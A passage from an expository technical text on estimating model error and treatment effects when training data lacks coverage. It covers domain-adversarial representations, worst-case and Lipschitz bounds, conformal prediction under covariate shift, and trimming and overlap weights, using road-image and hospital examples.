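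These results concern bounded weights, but common support can hold even when the weights are unbounded. If 100 independent, normally distributed features each shift by half a standard deviation, the supports still match exactly, but the median deployment input has a weight of e^12.5, or about 270,000. A developer with 10,000 training images would have almost none that resemble a typical deployment image, and in practice could not distinguish this situation from a real gap in coverage.

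### More features help one assumption and hurt the other

The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes a tension between unconfoundedness and positivity. Recording more about each patient usually makes unconfoundedness more plausible, because fewer reasons for the doctor's choice remain hidden. But more information also makes treatment easier to predict, which pushes propensity scores towards 0 and 1. (There are exceptions to the first half. Adjusting for some variables can introduce bias.)

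The same trade-off applies to the road images. If the inputs record all three lighting conditions, the average loss within each condition is the same in training and deployment, but the training data has no night images. If coarser readings merge dusk and night into one dark group, common support holds, but the average loss in that group changes because half of the group is night in deployment. If the night error is 40%, the dark group's error rises from 10% to 25% and the overall risk is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 25% = 17%, but the weighted estimate is still 8%. Removing a feature has turned missing coverage into a change in the loss given the recorded inputs, and neither problem can be detected from the training data.

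Some features are safe to remove. Suppose the customer's cameras stamp a logo in the corner of every photograph and no training photograph has one. Then every deployment input is formally uncovered, and every exact weight is zero. If the logo affects neither the presence of a pedestrian nor the classifier's output, the developer can ignore it and return to weights of 0.5 for day and 1.5 for dusk.

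*A First Course in Causal Inference* states the general rule for treatment effects. If unconfoundedness holds given the features x, and the mean outcomes with and without treatment depend on x only through a summary r(x), then adjusting for r(x) is enough. Statisticians call such a summary a *prognostic score*. Positivity then has to hold only for r(x). This is never harder to satisfy than positivity for x, because the propensity score given r(x) is an average of the propensity scores of patients who share that value of r(x).

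Choosing the summary r(x) requires knowledge about outcomes, but the uncovered group has no observed outcomes. Among treated patients with healthy kidneys or mild disease, complications may depend only on age. If a hospital then drops kidney function from the analysis, it assumes that the same holds for patients with severe disease. According to the textbook, theory and methods for using such summaries with many features are still missing.

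### Representations in which the two groups overlap

Machine-learning researchers have tried to get round the conflict by training a network to find a suitable summary. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, describe the best-known design, the *domain-adversarial network*, which has three parts:

- An encoder turns each input x into a representation z.
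- A label classifier predicts the label from z and learns from the labelled training inputs.
- A domain classifier tries to tell from z whether an input came from training or deployment.

Training adjusts the encoder to reduce the label classifier's error and increase the domain classifier's error. If training succeeds completely, the encoder's output z has the same distribution in training and deployment, and the label classifier makes few errors on the training data.

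An encoder can make training and deployment inputs overlap only by discarding information. If the developer can recover the input x exactly from the encoder's output z, then z has the same density ratios as x, and the inputs missing from the training data are still missing. The result therefore depends on what the encoder discards.

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) show in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that the probability of a label given a representation z can change between training and deployment even under covariate shift, where p(y | x) stays the same. The probability given z is the average of p(y | x) over all inputs x that share z, weighted by how often each input occurs, and these weights may differ between training and deployment. It is certain to stay the same if all inputs with the same z have the same label probabilities, meaning that the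 information discarded by z does not affect the label once z is known.

In an invented example, a developer has two features for each road image: the lighting and whether the image contains a bright upright shape. The shape is a sunlit pedestrian in daytime images but a lamp post in night images, where the pedestrians appear only in images without the shape.

| Lighting | Bright shape | Pedestrian | Training images | Deployment images |
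|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | yes | yes | 500 | 0 |
| Day | no | no | 500 | 0 |
| Night | yes | no | 0 | 500 |
| Night | no | yes | 0 | 500 |

With both features, covariate shift holds and the uncovered share is 100%. An encoder that keeps only the shape gives the training and deployment images identical distributions. Every weight is then 1, as is the average, the domain classifier does no better than chance, and each deployment image has a training image at distance zero. The rule "a bright shape means a pedestrian" has no errors in training, so the weighted estimate of the deployment error is 0%, but the true error is 100%. Unlabelled night images can't distinguish this case from one in which bright shapes also mean pedestrians at night and the same encoder and rule make no errors.

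Johansson and colleagues give a similar example with two numerical features, in which each feature overlaps fully on its own but the pair never does. In training, the features always have opposite signs. In deployment, they always have the same sign. The label is 1 when the second feature is positive. An encoder that keeps only the second feature leads to a perfect classifier. One that keeps only the first also allows a perfect training score, by predicting 1 when that feature is negative, but the same rule is wrong about every deployment input. (The paper's text prints this threshold the wrong way round.)

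They also prove a bound on the deployment risk with three terms: a weighted training loss, a penalty for representations that are rare or absent in training, and a measure of the harm from information the encoder discards. A developer can estimate the first two from the available data but not the third, which can grow while the encoder reduces the others.

### Why matching can raise the deployment error

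Researchers often justify domain-adversarial networks with a bound by Ben-David and others. The deployment error is at most the training error, plus a distance between the two input distributions, plus the lowest combined error that any single classifier could achieve on both. Matching the representations reduces the distance, but it can increase the last term.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, construct an extreme case. Training inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2 and label 0 below. Deployment inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2 and label 0 above. A classifier that predicts 1 only between −1/2 and 3/2 is perfect on both. An encoder that adds 1 to every training input and subtracts 1 from every deployment input makes both groups uniform between 0 and 1, but the upper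 half then has label 1 in training and label 0 in deployment, and the lower half the reverse. Any prediction at a given point is now right for one group and wrong for the other, so the two error rates always add up to 100%, and lowering the training error raises the deployment error by the same amount.

Matching also causes errors when the label proportions differ. Wu and colleagues consider training images that are half dogs and half cats, and deployment images that are a quarter dogs and three quarters cats. If the representations match exactly, the label classifier must predict the same share of dogs in both groups. A classifier with no training errors therefore predicts dog for half of the deployment images, so it mislabels at least a quarter of them. In general, with exact matching and no training errors, the deployment error is at least the difference between the two shares of dogs.

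Zhao and colleagues prove a related lower bound that allows for imperfect matching and some training error. With perfect matching, it is much weaker than the bound from the counting argument. For the cats and dogs, it guarantees only that the two error rates add up to at least about 2.4%, rather than 25%. Both bounds are zero when the label shares agree, as in Zhao and colleagues' own example, so equal label shares do not make matching safe.

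Matching can still help a lot. A standard test trains on handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and deploys on MNIST-M, which overlays such digits with colour photographs. The exact supports do not overlap. Johansson and colleagues report that earlier networks trained only on the plain digits classified more than 55% of the new images correctly, those that also used unlabelled deployment images more than 80%, and those trained with deployment labels more than 95%. The encoder could apparently discard the background in these images without losing much information about the digit.

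The gain depends on the label shares. Wu and colleagues trained networks on one collection of digits and deployed them on another, USPS, and also did the reverse. In some tests the deployment data contained only five of the ten digits. The table gives deployment accuracy, and its last column is for one of several relaxed methods they propose.

| Training → deployment | Deployment digits | No matching | Exact matching | Relaxed matching |
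|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → USPS | 0–9 | 66.7% | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| USPS → MNIST | 0–9 | 49.4% | 81.9% | 75.6% |
| MNIST → USPS | 0–4 | 74.3% | 50.0% | 81.0% |
| MNIST → USPS | 5–9 | 59.5% | 28.2% | 60.8% |
| USPS → MNIST | 0–4 | 69.4% | 57.6% | 83.5% |
| USPS → MNIST | 5–9 | 30.3% | 37.1% | 41.1% |

Exact matching helped in both tests with all ten digits and hurt in three of the four with only five. Johansson and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed digits from the deployment set one after another. When the training and deployment images both came from MNIST, training already covered every deployment digit and there was nothing to correct, yet the matched networks became steadily worse as more digits were removed. When they kept the encoder and refitted only the label classifier on deployment labels, accuracy nearly reached that of a network trained fully on those labels.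 The representation therefore still contained most of the information about the digits, but a classifier fitted to the training labels did not use it correctly.

In Zhao and colleagues' digit experiments, deployment accuracy rose quickly for about ten iterations and then slowly fell, while training accuracy kept rising. A developer without deployment labels would see only the rising training accuracy and would not know when to stop.

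The relaxed methods require only that the deployment density of z be at most 1 + β times its training density, for some chosen β, rather than that the two distributions be equal. This condition is common support with bounded weights, applied to the representation, so training may include digits that deployment lacks. For the cats and dogs, a β of at least 0.5 allows a perfect classifier, because cats are 1.5 times as common in deployment as in training. The right value depends on the deployment labels, which the developer does not have. The last column of the table uses β = 4. With β = 1 or 2, the same method scored about 49% on USPS digits 5–9, worse than no matching.

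Even with a suitable β, the encoder can still map deployment cats to the same region as training dogs. Wu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the deployment inputs form connected clusters, each with a single label, and that each cluster overlaps the training inputs. In their example, the training data contains small and medium-sized animals, and the deployment data contains medium-sized and large ones. A continuous encoder cannot split a connected cluster between two separate regions, so it must keep the large cats with the medium-sized ones, whose labels are known.

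Dusk images might connect night images to the training data in the same way, if street scenes darken gradually and their correct labels stay the same as they darken. The developer can check without labels that there are images at every stage between dusk and night, but would need labelled night images to check that no cluster mixes images with and without pedestrians.

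## Bounding the answer instead of estimating it

The road-image developer cannot learn the night error e from day and dusk images, but an error rate always lies between 0 and 1. The deployment risk, 0.05 + 0.3e, therefore lies between 0.05 and 0.35. This is an example of *partial identification*, in which the data and the stated assumptions narrow a quantity to an interval but not to a single value. An interval 30 percentage points wide may be too wide to use, but assumptions that link night to dusk can narrow it.

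### Worst-case bounds

Manski (1990), in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, derived intervals of this kind for treatment effects, where the missing data are the outcomes people would have had under a treatment they did not receive. As the blog post *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019) explains, the method fills in the missing outcomes twice, once with the lowest possible value and once with the highest. For a loss that always lies between a and b, the same step gives

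covered term + (uncovered share) × a ≤ R(f) ≤ covered term + (uncovered share) × b.

With the zero-one loss, the width of the interval equals the uncovered share. The developer has already calculated the lower end, 5% (the plain weighted error), and the upper end, 35% (one minus the weighted accuracy). These are the correct worst-case bounds, although they looked contradictory as estimates.

No narrower interval is valid without further assumptions, because the two worlds that share the developer's data have risks of 5% and 35%. More day and dusk images would only reduce the sampling error at each end. With 1,000 images, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points. Since the true risk cannot be close to both ends at once, a 95% confidence interval needs to extend only 1.645 standard errors beyond each end, instead of the usual 1.96. It therefore runs from about 3.8% to 36.2%.

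Worst-case bounds are sometimes enough for a decision. A customer who can tolerate a 40% error rate can accept the classifier, and one who needs less than 4% can reject it. If night made up 2% of deployment instead of 30%, the interval would be only 2 points wide. But the loss must have a known maximum. Squared error on an unlimited scale has no maximum, so the upper bound would be infinite no matter how small the uncovered share was.

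### Limiting how fast the error can change

A classifier that is wrong about 10% of dusk images is unlikely to be wrong about every night image. To use this, the developer needs a measure of how similar the conditions are. Suppose day, dusk and night have light levels of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, and assume that the error rate is *Lipschitz*, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of light.

With a slope limit of L = 1, the night error can differ from the dusk error by at most 0.2, so the night error is at most 0.10 + 0.2 = 0.30. The day images give a weaker limit of 0.05 + 0.8 = 0.85. Using the tighter limit, the risk is at most 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.14. A different L would give a different interval.

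| Slope limit L | Night error | Deployment risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.083 | 8.3% to 11.7% | 7.5% to 8.5% |
| 0.5 | 0% to 20% | 5% to 11% |
| 1 | 0% to 30% | 5% to 14% |
| 2 | 0% to 50% | 5% to 20% |
| 4.5 or more | 0% to 100% | 5% to 35% |

The error rises by 0.05 between day and dusk, over a distance of 0.6, so the slope limit must be at least 0.083. The day and dusk images cannot show whether 0.083 or any larger limit still holds between dusk and night, so the limit there is an assumption. A camera sensor might work well down to a light level of 0.2 and then produce mostly noise, in which case the error would rise steeply just below the range that the images cover.

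The result also depends on how the developer measures light. Day is three times as bright as dusk, and dusk is three times as bright as night, so the two gaps are equal on a logarithmic scale. A limit of L = 1 on the original scale lets the error change by up to 60 points between day and dusk. If the developer allows the same 60 points on the logarithmic scale, the error can also change by up to 60 points between dusk and night. The night error could then reach 70%, and the upper bound on the risk would rise from 14% to 26%.

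Another possible assumption is monotonicity, meaning that the classifier never does better in darker conditions. The night error is then at least 10% and the risk is at least 8%. Monotonicity alone leaves the upper bound on the risk at 35%, but together with L = 1 it gives an interval from 8% to 14%.

### Bounds for many uncovered inputs

Real inputs have more than one feature, and many may be uncovered. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2024) extends the calculation to this case. The paper studies *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates the average reward of a *target policy* from data recorded under a different *logging policy*. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as which article to show each visitor to a website. Data are missing when the target policy would show some visitors an article that the logging policy never showed them.

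For a single article, the method works as follows:

1. Split the target policy's average reward into the contribution of visitors who had some chance of seeing the article under the logging policy and the contribution of those who had none.
2. Estimate the covered contribution by importance weighting.
3. Fit a smooth model μ̂(x) of the average reward, using only covered visitors who saw the article.
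4. Give every visitor i a value tᵢ for the average reward among visitors with the same features. Choose the values that make the uncovered contribution as small as possible, subject to tᵢ = μ̂(xᵢ) for covered visitors and |tᵢ − tⱼ| ≤ L · d(xᵢ, xⱼ) for every pair, where d is a distance between feature lists.
5. Add this minimum to the covered contribution to get the lower bound, then repeat with the largest possible values for the upper bound.

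The bounds for the whole policy come from doing this for every article and adding the results.

The fourth step is a *linear program*, which minimises a weighted sum under linear constraints. With n visitors it has about n²/2 constraints, and a general-purpose solver could need on the order of n⁵ operations. Khan and colleagues prove that the solution has a simple formula. For an uncovered visitor i,

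lowest tᵢ = the maximum over covered j of μ̂(xⱼ) − L · d(xᵢ, xⱼ),

highest tᵢ = the minimum over covered j of μ̂(xⱼ) + L · d(xᵢ, xⱼ).

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, any value outside that range is set to the nearer endpoint. For n visitors, the calculation takes about n² operations, so 10,000 visitors require about 10⁸ operations instead of 10²⁰. The calculation for night used the same formula with two covered points.

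The formula leaves out the constraints between uncovered points because they never tighten the result. Suppose the customer also has images from moonless nights, with a light level of 0. The dusk images limit the error on these to 0.10 + 0.3 = 0.40. The ordinary night images, which are 0.1 away and have an error of at most 0.30, give the same limit. A limit that goes through another uncovered point is never tighter than the direct one, because the detour is at least as long as the direct route. The omitted constraints can matter when the analyst combines a slope limit with monotonicity, because one uncovered point's lower limit can then apply to another that ranks above it, without any adjustment for the distance between them.

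With unlimited data the interval converges to the narrowest one that the slope limit allows, but it may do so slowly. Each end depends on the value of the reward function at particular covered points, and a flexible model needs a lot of data to estimate a function at a point when there are many features. With d features, the mean squared error of the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to

n^(−2/(d + 2)),

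and Khan and colleagues prove that no estimator has a better worst-case rate, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the typical error therefore takes 8 times as much data with one feature, 128 times with five and 1,024 times with eight. Worst-case bounds need only 4 times as much, because they do not use the reward function outside the covered average. The slow rate also rules out standard confidence intervals for the smoothness bounds.

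### Two tests with known answers

Khan and colleagues tested the method on a yeast dataset with 1,299 examples, eight features and four classes. Each action was a guess at the class, and a correct guess earned a reward of 1. The target policy drew its guesses from the probabilities of a logistic regression. The logging policy did the same but never guessed a class with a probability below 5%. The table shows the share of 10,000 simulated samples in which the interval, widened by 0.01 at each end, contained the true average reward.

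| Slope limit L | 1,000 examples | 5,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 59.7% | 85.9% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 64.6% | 89.7% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 70.6% | 93.1% | 98.4% |
| None (worst case) | 75.0% | 95.6% | 99.2% |

The last row uses only the fact that rewards lie between 0 and 1, which is true by construction, so its misses come from sampling error. The 0.01 is the intervals' only allowance for sampling error, so with 1,000 examples they should not be treated as 95% confidence intervals.

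The row for L = 2 shows that the absence of a contradiction is weak evidence for a limit. With 5,000 examples, the fitted reward model stayed within this limit in 99.5% of samples, so almost no analyst would have had a reason to reject it. With 10,000 examples, the model stayed within it in only 10.6% of samples, and in the rest the linear program had no solution, which counted as a miss. The check also depends on the model, since a smoother fit to the same data allows a smaller L.

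The same paper compares its intervals with those from an earlier method by Ben-Michael and colleagues. In a version of the yeast test with each feature reduced to two values and L = 1, the earlier method's intervals were 43% to 58% wider on average. Part of the extra width is there because the earlier method allows for errors in fitting the reward function, using a confidence band instead of a single fitted curve.

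A second test used an hour of data from Yahoo's front page in May 2009, with 16,628 visits and five features per visitor. Yahoo had chosen the featured article uniformly at random, so the full data could be used to find the right answer for any policy. Khan and colleagues kept 10,086 of the visits to imitate a more selective logging policy. Under that policy, visitors who scored 0.5 or less on a feature that correlates with clicking saw only the more promising-seeming half of the articles. The target policies lowered this cutoff, so they would show the other articles to some visitors who had never seen them.

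| Target cutoff | Data points without overlap | Reduction in width from L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16.8% | 73.5% |
| 0.30 | 10.8% | 79.1% |
| 0.35 | 7.0% | 83.7% |
| 0.40 | 4.3% | 91.5% |

The last column compares the smoothness intervals with worst-case ones, which must allow for the possibility that every uncovered visitor clicks. Even L = 1 is a fairly loose assumption here, because it lets the click probabilities of two visitors at opposite ends of one feature's range differ by any amount. A single prediction from the fitted model overestimated the click rate, most for the lowest cutoffs, where the intervals were also widest. For the larger slope limits, the intervals consistently overlapped the 95% confidence interval from the uniformly random data.

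To choose L, Khan and colleagues recommend working backwards from a decision. If Yahoo required a click rate of at least 4.5% before using the policy with a cutoff of 0.30, the bounds would guarantee that rate for any L up to 0.5. Someone who knows the site can then judge whether click rates could change faster than that. For the road images, a customer who requires an error below 15% needs L to be below about 1.17, so the developer must judge whether the error could rise by more than about 23 points from dusk to night.

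### Taking the slope limit from the covered data

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, replace the chosen slope limit with a rule. They assume that the function's slope in each direction never goes outside the range that it takes within the training support. In one dimension, the upper bound at an uncovered x is then the minimum over covered points x₀ of

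f(x₀) + (largest covered slope in the direction of x) × |x − x₀|,

and the lower bound is the maximum of the same expression with the smallest slope. A second-order version assumes instead that the curvature stays within its covered range. It starts from the actual slope at x₀ and adds half the most extreme curvature times the squared distance. Both versions follow from Taylor's theorem.

To see how the versions differ, suppose the developer has images at every light level from 0.3 to 0.9, and the error follows the curve

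0.05 + 0.139 × (0.9 − light)².

This gives the usual 5% for day and 10% for dusk. As the light falls from day to dusk, the rate at which the error rises grows from 0 to 0.167. The first-order bounds therefore put the night error between 10% and 13.3%. A plain slope limit of 0.167 would give 6.7% to 13.3%. The derivative rule gives a higher lower bound because the error never falls with darkness inside the covered range, and the rule assumes the same holds outside it.

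This curve has constant curvature, so the second-order bounds reduce to a single value, 13.9%, which lies outside the first-order interval. If the curve keeps bending the same way below dusk, its slope becomes steeper than any measured from the images, and the first-order assumption is false. The developer has to choose between the assumptions without any night data.

The method has practical advantages over a single global limit. Inside the support, where the data already determine the function, both bounds equal it. Outside, the bounds widen with distance from the data, and the analyst does not have to locate the edge of the support. Pfister and Bühlmann also show how to add the bounds to the output of an existing regression method and prove that the resulting estimates are consistent. But the method assumes that the function behaves no more extremely outside the support than inside it,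 which the slope limit left to the analyst's judgement.

### Worst-case bounds on a treatment effect

Causal analysts can report similar intervals for treatment effects. The original worst-case bounds allowed for both unmeasured confounding and missing overlap, and for a yes-or-no outcome their interval for the average effect always includes zero. In *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025) assume unconfoundedness but not overlap (positivity). They also assume that outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and they use worst-case values only for patients whose propensity score is too extreme.

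In the hospital example, nobody with severe kidney disease received the drug. The earlier complication rates without the drug (10% for healthy kidneys, 20% for mild disease and 40% for severe disease) give an overall rate of 22%. With the drug, the overall rate is between 5% and 35%, so the drug's average effect is between a reduction of 17 percentage points and an increase of 13. This interval is 30 points wide, which again equals the uncovered share of patients. It contains zero, so the hospital still does not know whether giving the drug to everyone would help. The interval can exclude zero when the uncovered group is small compared with the effect elsewhere.

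The method also applies when positivity holds but some propensity scores are tiny. The analyst picks a threshold c, uses the worst-case values of Y(1) for patients with scores of c or less, and does the same for Y(0) among patients with scores of 1 − c or more. The width before any sampling error is

P(e(x) ≤ c) + P(e(x) ≥ 1 − c).

If doctors give the drug to one in a thousand patients with severe disease, a single complication in that group can move the inverse-propensity estimate by 30 points. A threshold of 0.01 puts the whole group in the worst-case part and gives a stable interval from 5% to 35%. A higher threshold makes the estimate steadier but widens the interval.

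Estimating the bounds is awkward because a small error in a propensity score can move a patient across the threshold. Susmann and colleagues replace the sharp cutoff with a gradual one that never gives a patient more weight than the cutoff would. This can only widen the interval, so it remains valid. They then fit models of treatment and outcome, adjust both to remove the main source of bias, and use a bootstrap to compute confidence intervals that are valid for a grid of thresholds at once. The analyst can therefore report the narrowest interval without invalidating it. The margin is slightly larger as a result, about 2.1 standard errors instead of 1.96 for a grid of 162 settings.

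In one simulation, Susmann and colleagues compared their bounds with a standard doubly robust estimator, which combines an outcome model with inverse-propensity weights. About a tenth of the simulated patients had extreme propensity scores, and the true effect was 0.227. Each row of the table averages over 5,000 datasets, and power is the share of datasets in which the interval excluded zero.

| Datasets | Patients | Mean width, standard | Mean width, bounds | Power, standard | Power, bounds |
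|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 51% | 34% |
| All | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 57% | 100% |
| With a weight above 100 | 100 | 1.90 | 0.46 | 3% | 49% |
| With a weight above 100 | 1,000 | 1.35 | 0.17 | 31% | 100% |

As the sample grows, the standard interval's mean width across all datasets rises from 0.52 to 0.90, because a larger sample is more likely to include a patient with a very large weight. Its median width falls from 0.41 to 0.19. The standard method is therefore often at least as precise as the bounds, but it sometimes gives an interval that covers nearly every possible effect. The bounds contained the true effect in at least 96.7% of the datasets in every row.

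Susmann and colleagues also reanalysed records of 5,735 critically ill patients, 2,184 of whom had a catheter inserted into the right side of the heart within a day of admission. The standard interval for the effect on 30-day survival ran from −1 to 1, the full range of possible values. The bounds put the effect between −0.10 and −0.03. They could be this narrow because very few patients had extreme propensity scores. The conclusion that the procedure lowered survival still depends on the 72 recorded features capturing every reason why doctors used it on sicker patients.

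### Bounds for policies that shift a dose

For a policy that changes everyone's exposure by a rule, such as a 20% cut, Koo and colleagues combine the covered estimate with a slope limit, L. They define a region in which treatments and features have adequate data, usually the smallest convex shape containing the observed combinations. Inside the region, they use an outcome model as usual. For each new exposure outside it, they take the predicted outcome at the nearest point inside, called an anchor, and allow it to change by up to L times the distance.

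In the earlier example of a 20% cut, a quarter of the new exposures fall below the observed minimum of 10 units, by 1 unit on average. If the risk of high blood pressure changes by at most 2 percentage points per unit, the policy's average outcome is known to within 0.25 × 2 × 1 = 0.5 points, which gives an interval 1 point wide. Worst-case bounds would give an interval 25 points wide.

All the uncovered exposures in this example share one anchor, at exactly 10 units. As with the camera locked at 10 milliseconds, no weights can represent it, so standard confidence intervals fail. Koo and colleagues solve this by moving the anchors slightly inside the region by different amounts, which spreads them over a thin layer but makes the interval slightly wider. The interval is also wider than necessary because each exposure uses only one anchor, whereas Khan, Saveski and Ugander's formula takes the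 tightest limit from all covered points.

The usual method relies on its outcome model everywhere. In simulations with two treatments and samples of 500 to 5,000, its nominal 95% intervals contained the truth in 60% to 98% of trials when the policy cut one treatment by 30%. Its low coverage was more closely related to the share of exposures outside the region than to the sample size. The new method's intervals had at least 95% coverage in every reported setting. When L was set to half the correct slope limit, coverage was still 97%, but it fell to 93% at a quarter of the limit.

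The method changed the conclusion of the study of pesticides and high blood pressure among 259 mothers. A policy that cut all seven pesticide classes together kept at least 97% of the new exposures inside the region. Cutting only the neonicotinoid class put a quarter of the new exposures outside the region at a 5% cut and nearly half at a 20% cut. The usual method found that the neonicotinoid policy was protective at every size of cut. When Koo and colleagues allowed the probability of high blood pressure to change by up to 15 points per standard deviation of exposure, the interval excluded zero only for cuts below 5%. Their formal guarantee does not cover this analysis, because they used the full sample to draw the region. When they drew it from separate parts of the data, the intervals were 4 to 28 times wider.

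### Prediction sets for a single uncovered input

A developer may also want to know how far to trust the prediction for a particular image. *Conformal prediction* produces a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It gives each possible label a score that is high when the label fits the classifier's output badly. It sets a threshold using the scores of the correct labels on held-out calibration images, and includes every label that scores no higher than the threshold.

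This fails under covariate shift if easy images are more common in the calibration data than in deployment, because, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the threshold then comes out too low. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct it with importance weights. Each calibration score gets a probability proportional to its weight, and the new image, whose correct score nobody knows, gets an infinite score with probability

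w(x) / (sum of the calibration weights + w(x)).

For a 90% guarantee, the threshold is the 90th percentile of this weighted distribution. If the infinite score has probability above 10%, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every label.

The 1,000 road images have weights that add up to 700. A new dusk image has a weight of 1.5, so its infinite score has a probability of 0.2%, and the threshold comes from the calibration images. Any new image with a weight above about 78 gets both labels, "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". If one training image in a thousand showed night, the weight for night would be 300, which is too large for this sample but not for a typical sample of 10,000 images. If no training images show night, the weight is infinite, and adding more day and dusk images doesn't help. When the prediction is a number instead of a label, a weight that is too large gives an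 infinite interval, as with Lei and Candès's method.

These sets are valid, since a set with every label always contains the correct one, but they give no information about pedestrians at night. They can also inflate the overall coverage figure. The method needs the weights only up to a constant factor, so its guarantee of at least 90% coverage applies separately to the deployment images that the training data covers. Night images have 100% coverage, so overall coverage is at least 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 100% = 93%.

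Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, with a target coverage of 90%. After they shifted the mix of inputs, ordinary conformal intervals contained the true value 82.2% of the time on average, while intervals with exact weights reached 90.8%. They created the shift by resampling existing measurements, so the test included no inputs outside the support of the training data.

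A prediction set can be finite even when the calibration data contain no similar inputs. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, gives the example of a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the training data and about 1% of deployment. Its weight is about 21, which is small enough for a finite set with 1,000 calibration examples, even though a sample of that size contains an average of only 0.5 members of the subgroup. The 90% guarantee is an average over all deployment inputs, so it could hold even if the sets for this subgroup were usually wrong.

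With estimated weights, an input of a kind absent from the training data can still get a finite set. If a classifier gives a night image a weight of 49, as in the earlier example, the infinite score has a probability of 6.5%. This is below 10%, so the set may contain only one label. The threshold for that set comes entirely from day and dusk images, and the guarantee no longer applies.

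## Narrowing the question to what the data covers

For the road images, dividing the weighted error by the average weight gives 7.1%, which is the exact error rate for day and dusk images alone. Importance weighting is therefore still valid if the developer asks only about inputs that the training data covers. Causal analysts narrow their question by dropping or down-weighting some patients, and designers of recommender systems do it by limiting which actions a new policy may take. A developer can also have a classifier return no prediction for some inputs.

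### Trimming a study population

*Trimming* removes people whose propensity scores are too close to 0 or 1 and estimates the treatment effect on the rest. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, describe a well-known rule that Crump, Hotz and colleagues published in 2009. It keeps only people with

α ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − α,

where α is a cutoff such as 0.1. The rule approximates the group whose average effect the data can estimate most precisely. If outcomes are equally noisy for every kind of patient, with and without treatment, the large-sample variance for a group is proportional to

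(average of 1/[e(x)(1 − e(x))] over the group) / (the group's share of the population).

Suppose the hospital's doctors give the drug to one in a thousand patients with severe kidney disease. The ratio is then about 304 for all patients and 7.2 without the severe group, so removing that group cuts the variance by a factor of 42. Also removing the patients with mild disease raises the ratio to 10.4, because their scores of 0.2 were not extreme and the sample is now smaller.

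The choice of α also changes the estimate. The drug lowers the complication rate by 5 percentage points for patients with healthy kidneys (from 10% to 5%) and by 10 points for those with mild disease (from 20% to 10%). With α = 0.1, the analyst keeps both groups and finds an average reduction of 7.1 points. With α = 0.25, only the patients with healthy kidneys remain, and the reduction is 5 points. Each figure is correct for the patients included in it but does not apply to all 1,000.

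Li and colleagues object that the result can be sensitive to the cutoff, and that a range of propensity scores is hard to translate into a description of actual patients. Trimming can also remove most of a study's sample. A cutoff of 0.1 discarded 90% of it in one example they cite. The same happens when one treatment group is much larger than the other, because nearly all the scores are then close to 0 or 1.

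Trimming does make estimates more precise, however. Lechner and Strittmatter (2017), in *Practical Procedures to Deal with Common Support Problems in Matching Estimation*, tested 46 procedures on German records of unemployed people, some of whom had received training vouchers. They assigned imaginary vouchers to some of the people who had received none, using a model of who received the real ones, so the true effect was known to be zero. Poor overlap increased the typical error of every estimator they tried, and dropping people without counterparts usually reduced it. They suggest dropping treated people whose propensity scores exceed the highest score, or the 99th percentile, among the untreated. Because the effect was zero for everyone, dropping people could not change the right answer, so the test shows the benefit of trimming but not its main drawback. Lechner and Strittmatter note that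 the change of population matters when effects differ between people.

### Overlap weights

Li and colleagues propose a gradual alternative to the cutoff. Their *overlap weights* weight each patient by the probability that the patient would have ended up in the other group, which is 1 − e(x) for treated patients and e(x) for untreated ones. In the hospital example, the 240 treated patients with healthy kidneys each get a weight of 0.4 and the 160 untreated ones a weight of 0.6, so the weights in each group add up to 96. For patients with mild disease, they add up to 48 in each group. After weighting, the two treatment groups have the same mix of patients, and no weight can exceed 1.

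The result is the average effect in a population where each kind of patient counts in proportion to e(x)(1 − e(x)). This product is largest at a propensity score of 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. If outcomes are equally noisy for all patients, overlap weights also give the smallest large-sample variance of any weights that balance the two groups in this way. For the hospital, the variance ratio falls to 6.9, slightly below the 7.2 from trimming.

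The hospital's records therefore support several answers, each for a different mix of patients.

| Population | Healthy | Mild | Severe | Change in complication rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 40% | 30% | 30% | between −17 and +13 points |
| Treated patients | 80% | 20% | 0% | −6 points |
| Overlap weights | 67% | 33% | 0% | −6.7 points |
| Trimmed, α = 0.1 | 57% | 43% | 0% | −7.1 points |
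| Trimmed, α = 0.25 | 100% | 0% | 0% | −5 points |

Li and colleagues argue that the overlap population is worth studying for its own sake because it consists of patients who currently receive either treatment in substantial numbers. They point out that an average over all patients describes the effect of switching everyone to the drug, which no hospital would do if the drug is known to harm some of them. They also note that many datasets do not represent a natural population, and that randomised trials often use whatever volunteers are available. By their account, Crump and colleagues had earlier treated the same weights as a way to cope with data that could not answer the main question.

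Both views are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on the decision being made. The overlap estimate is useful to a doctor who is unsure about a patient with mild disease, but not to a committee reviewing the hospital's ban on the drug for severe disease, because patients with severe disease have a weight of zero.

### Recommendation logs with untried actions

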